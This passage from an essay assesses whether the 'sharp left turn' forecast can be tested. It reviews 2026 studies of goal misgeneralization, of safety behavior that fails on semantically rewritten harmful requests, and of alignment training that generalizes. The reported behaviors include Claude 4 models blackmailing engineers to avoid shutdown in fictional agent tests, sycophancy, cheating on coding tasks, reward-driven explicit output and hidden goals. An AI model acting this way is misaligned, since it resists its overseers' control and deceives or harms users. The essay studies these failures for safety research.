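Clear examples of people applying the term to specific AI systems from 2026 are hard to find. The Longterm Wiki's 2026 report combines both meanings, but it is about a future scenario.

The only post from 2026 on LessWrong's page for the term is Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), from March. Kendiukhov thinks people who worry about AI spend too little time imagining how incompetently humanity might handle it. One of his examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to respond to every prompt with the most explicit text it could produce.

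That example fits neither meaning of "sharp left turn", because the model made no leap in capability and its bad behavior was exactly what training had taught it, not a failure to generalize. It still bears on the hope that small steps will let developers catch and correct problems. The failure at OpenAI was very visible, but the team was asleep and noticed it only after the training run had finished.

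## Can the original claim be tested without a capability jump?

Researchers can test the original claim without waiting for a capability jump by measuring an AI's competence and its good behavior together in situations far from its training. The result does not depend on how quickly the AI acquired its abilities.

### Telling a wrong goal from a failure

A test for a gap between capability and alignment has to rule out mere incompetence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) therefore defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent in a new situation is very bad at achieving the intended goal but good at achieving some other goal.

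The classic example is the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skillfully but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem with 108 agents. They trained each agent to find one or two colored shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then observed it in mazes with pairs of other objects. They scored each object by how strongly an agent seemed to prefer it. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for about 90 percent of the pairs they had left out of the scoring. Shape usually mattered more than color, and agents that had learned to seek one object kept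 some of that preference after training on another.

These agents were competent outside their training, but their reward hadn't determined what they would pursue there. This fits Soares's idea that the goal is a free parameter. However, their training didn't specify what to do with two unfamiliar objects, so it's hard to call their choices disobedient. Brown and Young could also predict many of the agents' preferences from the training history, so a goal can be a free parameter and still be predictable.

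The evidence is less clear for language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for goal misgeneralization as a single weak positive, because the observed behavior may have been random or inconsistent. Tests of whether a repair generalizes are also hard to interpret. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) requires such tests to use new scenarios with the same underlying cause. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different failures, so a repair for one may be sound even if it doesn't help with the other.

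### Competence without refusal

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring the gap directly. The researchers rewrote questions and requests by a fixed rule that makes the text look very different but preserves its meaning. At first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on the rewritten questions and gave no harmful answers to the rewritten requests. The researchers then taught models to work with the new form, through further training or examples in the prompt.

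The table shows some results for models that received further training. Competence is the average score on MMLU, science questions and grade-school mathematics. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely.

| Model | Competence, ordinary text | Competence, rewritten text | Unsafe answers, ordinary text | Unsafe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
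| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 77% | 13% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 58% | 4% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmless training examples only | 60% | 60% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 38% | 4% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 51% | 80% | 78% |

The third row is the most informative because Li and colleagues left out the rewritten harmful examples, which made up a tenth of the training data in the other rows and might have taught the models to misbehave. Without those examples, Llama was as competent on rewritten text as on ordinary text, but its unsafe answers still rose from 2 to 40 percent. Qwen is a partial exception because it lost most of its mathematical ability, and Mistral was already so unsafe that it had little room to get worse.

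Google's Gemini 3 Flash learned the new form only from examples in its prompt. Its score fell by at most about 7 percentage points on any competence test, while the share of its answers that were unsafe rose from 2 to 43 percent. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsafe share rose from 0 to 12 percent.

Other kinds of good behavior also got worse. Gemini sided with a user against the correct answer 52 percent of the time in ordinary text and 69 percent in rewritten text. When the right answer was that nobody could tell, it fell back on stereotypes in 2 percent of cases in ordinary text and 16 percent in rewritten text. GPT-4.1 mini showed similar increases on both tests.

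This resembles Soares's claim in that learning the new form restored the models' skills but didn't fully restore their good behavior. However, the models were only doing in the new form what they could already do in ordinary writing. They hadn't mastered a new field, let alone one that would let them reshape the world. They may also have failed to recognize harmful requests in the unfamiliar form, which isn't the same as having a different goal. Li and colleagues don't know whether the models translate the text internally or learn a shallower mapping, and they suggest that filters and more careful reasoning can suppress the effect.

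### Working out what the user wants

Another approach is to compare many models and check whether alignment rises with capability. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models, but it uses "task alignment" to mean identifying the task a user has in mind.

In their tests, a simulated user begins with a vague request, such as something to keep a child busy. The model can ask questions before it commits to a task, and the researchers check whether it ranks the right task first among 15 candidates. With the vaguest requests, models succeeded an average of 22 percent of the time in shopping, 28 percent in professional work and 32 percent in coding.

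All 14 models did about equally well at the shopping task once they knew what to buy, scoring between 81 and 88 percent. But their scores for how highly they ranked the right product varied from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability explained 43 percent of the variation between models in professional work and 50 percent in coding. Dai and colleagues attributed another 39 percent in each to something independent of capability, although the statistical evidence was weaker for professional work.

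A more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at finding out what people want. This is only weak evidence for the original claim because the researchers compared different models instead of following one model from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones. Finding out what someone wants is also arguably a capability. Soares was worried about an AI that understands its developers' wishes but doesn't adopt them, whereas these models often didn't understand what the user wanted. Their main weakness was in asking questions. On a smaller set of shopping tasks, their median success rate rose from about 25 percent to 49.5 percent when they read conversations that humans had conducted with the simulated user.

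### Good behavior that carried over

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports much more encouraging results. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that it hadn't trained on, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and the declines were significant on 3.

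In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that invite cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. That score leaves plenty of room for cheating, but it's striking that conversations about health had any effect on it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested less favorable explanations for their results. Rewarding ordinary helpfulness in the same kinds of conversation as in the main experiment produced no significant gains. Capability didn't fall, and scores on a software engineering test rose from 23 to 31 percent. The model trained on good traits refused more often, in 2.7 percent of everyday chats compared with 1.5 percent, but it was still better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

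These experiments are good evidence that alignment can generalize. They don't show that it generalizes as far as capability does, because good behavior spread from health into a field, such as programming, that the rest of the training already covered. Soares's forecast is about fields where the system becomes competent without being trained for them.

The results do bear on Soares's reasons for the forecast. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that honesty in medicine and in programming depends on a common trait, so training can strengthen both at once. If many kinds of good behavior are connected like this, alignment may have something like the attractor well that he thought it lacked. But bad behavior seems to be connected too. Researchers had earlier found that models trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful advice and deceiving people.

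Anthropic found a gap in its models' safety training and repaired it fairly successfully. Nearly all of the safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the models could act on their own, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the main cause was safety training that had worked in chat but didn't cover these situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar experiment, in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent.

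Kutasov and colleagues first gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. They then tried less similar examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. These worked as well as the best of the closer examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved behavior in a broader audit.

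Another disadvantage of training on situations close to the test was that it improved the test results without reducing misconduct in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved, like the staff of OpenMind in Soares's story. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, and improvements from this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning.

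People who expect to repair alignment step by step can reasonably cite this work. The developers found a failure before it did serious harm, and they found remedies that generalized well beyond the training examples. They also acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work on more capable models, and that their audits can't rule out dangerous behavior in situations they haven't tried.

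### Predicting stronger systems

Because researchers can run these tests only on existing systems, the results are evidence about Soares's forecast only to the extent that weaker systems are a guide to much stronger ones. A small artificial experiment shows how even success in training can be misleading.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of several policies, or ways of behaving. If policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ on the training tasks, the model's expected reward is

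*J* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Training shifts weight toward the policies with the highest rewards. The formula does not include how those policies behave on other tasks. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead over the other, even if it behaves much worse outside training.

To demonstrate this, Barzdukas and colleagues gave a small language model two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses questions labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. After training on questions labeled A, the model's accuracy on them rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero, even though the questions differed only in their labels. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks labeled 2025 didn't fix the model's performance on tasks labeled 2026, and training on those didn't fix its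 performance on tasks labeled 2027. This failure would be a problem for anyone relying on yearly corrections, but the researchers built it in deliberately, so they have shown only that it is possible.

Other researchers are trying to predict how alignment training generalizes. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values. Predictions based on patterns of activity inside the models had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on written descriptions of the values. The highest correlation their approach could have achieved was about 0.89, so much of the effect remains unpredicted even in fairly small models.

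*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test closer to the problem. A forecaster learns from 12 weaker models which training data lead to misbehavior, then predicts the behavior of five stronger models trained on different data. Good predictions would be reassuring, but only for the range of capability between existing models.

### What would change Soares's mind?

Soares expected people to complain that his forecast was unfalsifiable. In a footnote to the June 2022 post, he imagined someone asking whether he would keep believing alignment was hard as evidence came in that it was easy. He replied that he didn't plan to ignore evidence, but was naming in advance some results, such as success on moral questions, that he wouldn't count as evidence against his view, partly so that he could refer back to the post later.

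He said two things could change his mind, besides the arrival of superintelligence without a sharp left turn. One was a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his picture of the sharp left turn. The other was AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds and said only that he hoped to recognize them.

Soares thought most of the evidence likely to give advance warning was already available in 2022, so people who weren't convinced by it would probably stay unconvinced until it was too late. He admitted that this made his forecast inconvenient.

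Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that the book's title would lead readers to expect plenty of evidence that building superintelligence will kill everyone, but that the book doesn't provide it. One reader of the essay objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count.

It is reasonable to expect good test results before the turn, but a good result can still be evidence against Soares's forecast. Suppose a good result is 90 percent likely if he is right and 95 percent likely if he is wrong. Someone who gave his forecast a 50 percent chance should lower it to about 49 percent after seeing one. If a good result is equally likely either way, neither a good nor a bad result on that test should change their mind. Soares's supporters can't dismiss OpenAI's results because they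 came from systems before the turn and still treat the failures on rewritten text as confirmation.

Soares also explained why alignment should fail, which makes some tests more informative than others. He expected an AI to lose its willingness to be shut down as it got better at planning, so moral quizzes are weak tests of his argument. Anthropic's blackmail tests are more relevant because they give the model a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 did nothing wrong in them, although it came after the models that had resorted to blackmail. This is only slight evidence against Soares's explanation, because Anthropic had worked hard to prevent that particular failure.

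Critics are right that the forecast can't be falsified as Soares left it, because he could always decide afterward that a threshold wasn't the one he had in mind. His supporters could fix this by stating in advance which unfamiliar fields an AI must master and how much they expect its willingness to be shut down to decline when it does. If several generations of AI mastered those fields without that decline, the original claim would lose support well before superintelligence.

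An AI that was hiding its goals could still pass all of these tests. Ruling that out would take something more like the technical understanding that Soares mentioned. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) begins to treat alignment as a problem in learning theory. The problem is to determine when success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has never met. The paper shows how to calculate the amount of independent testing needed to establish that a system satisfies a given collection of requirements, but it is still an open question when that success extends to requirements outside the collection.
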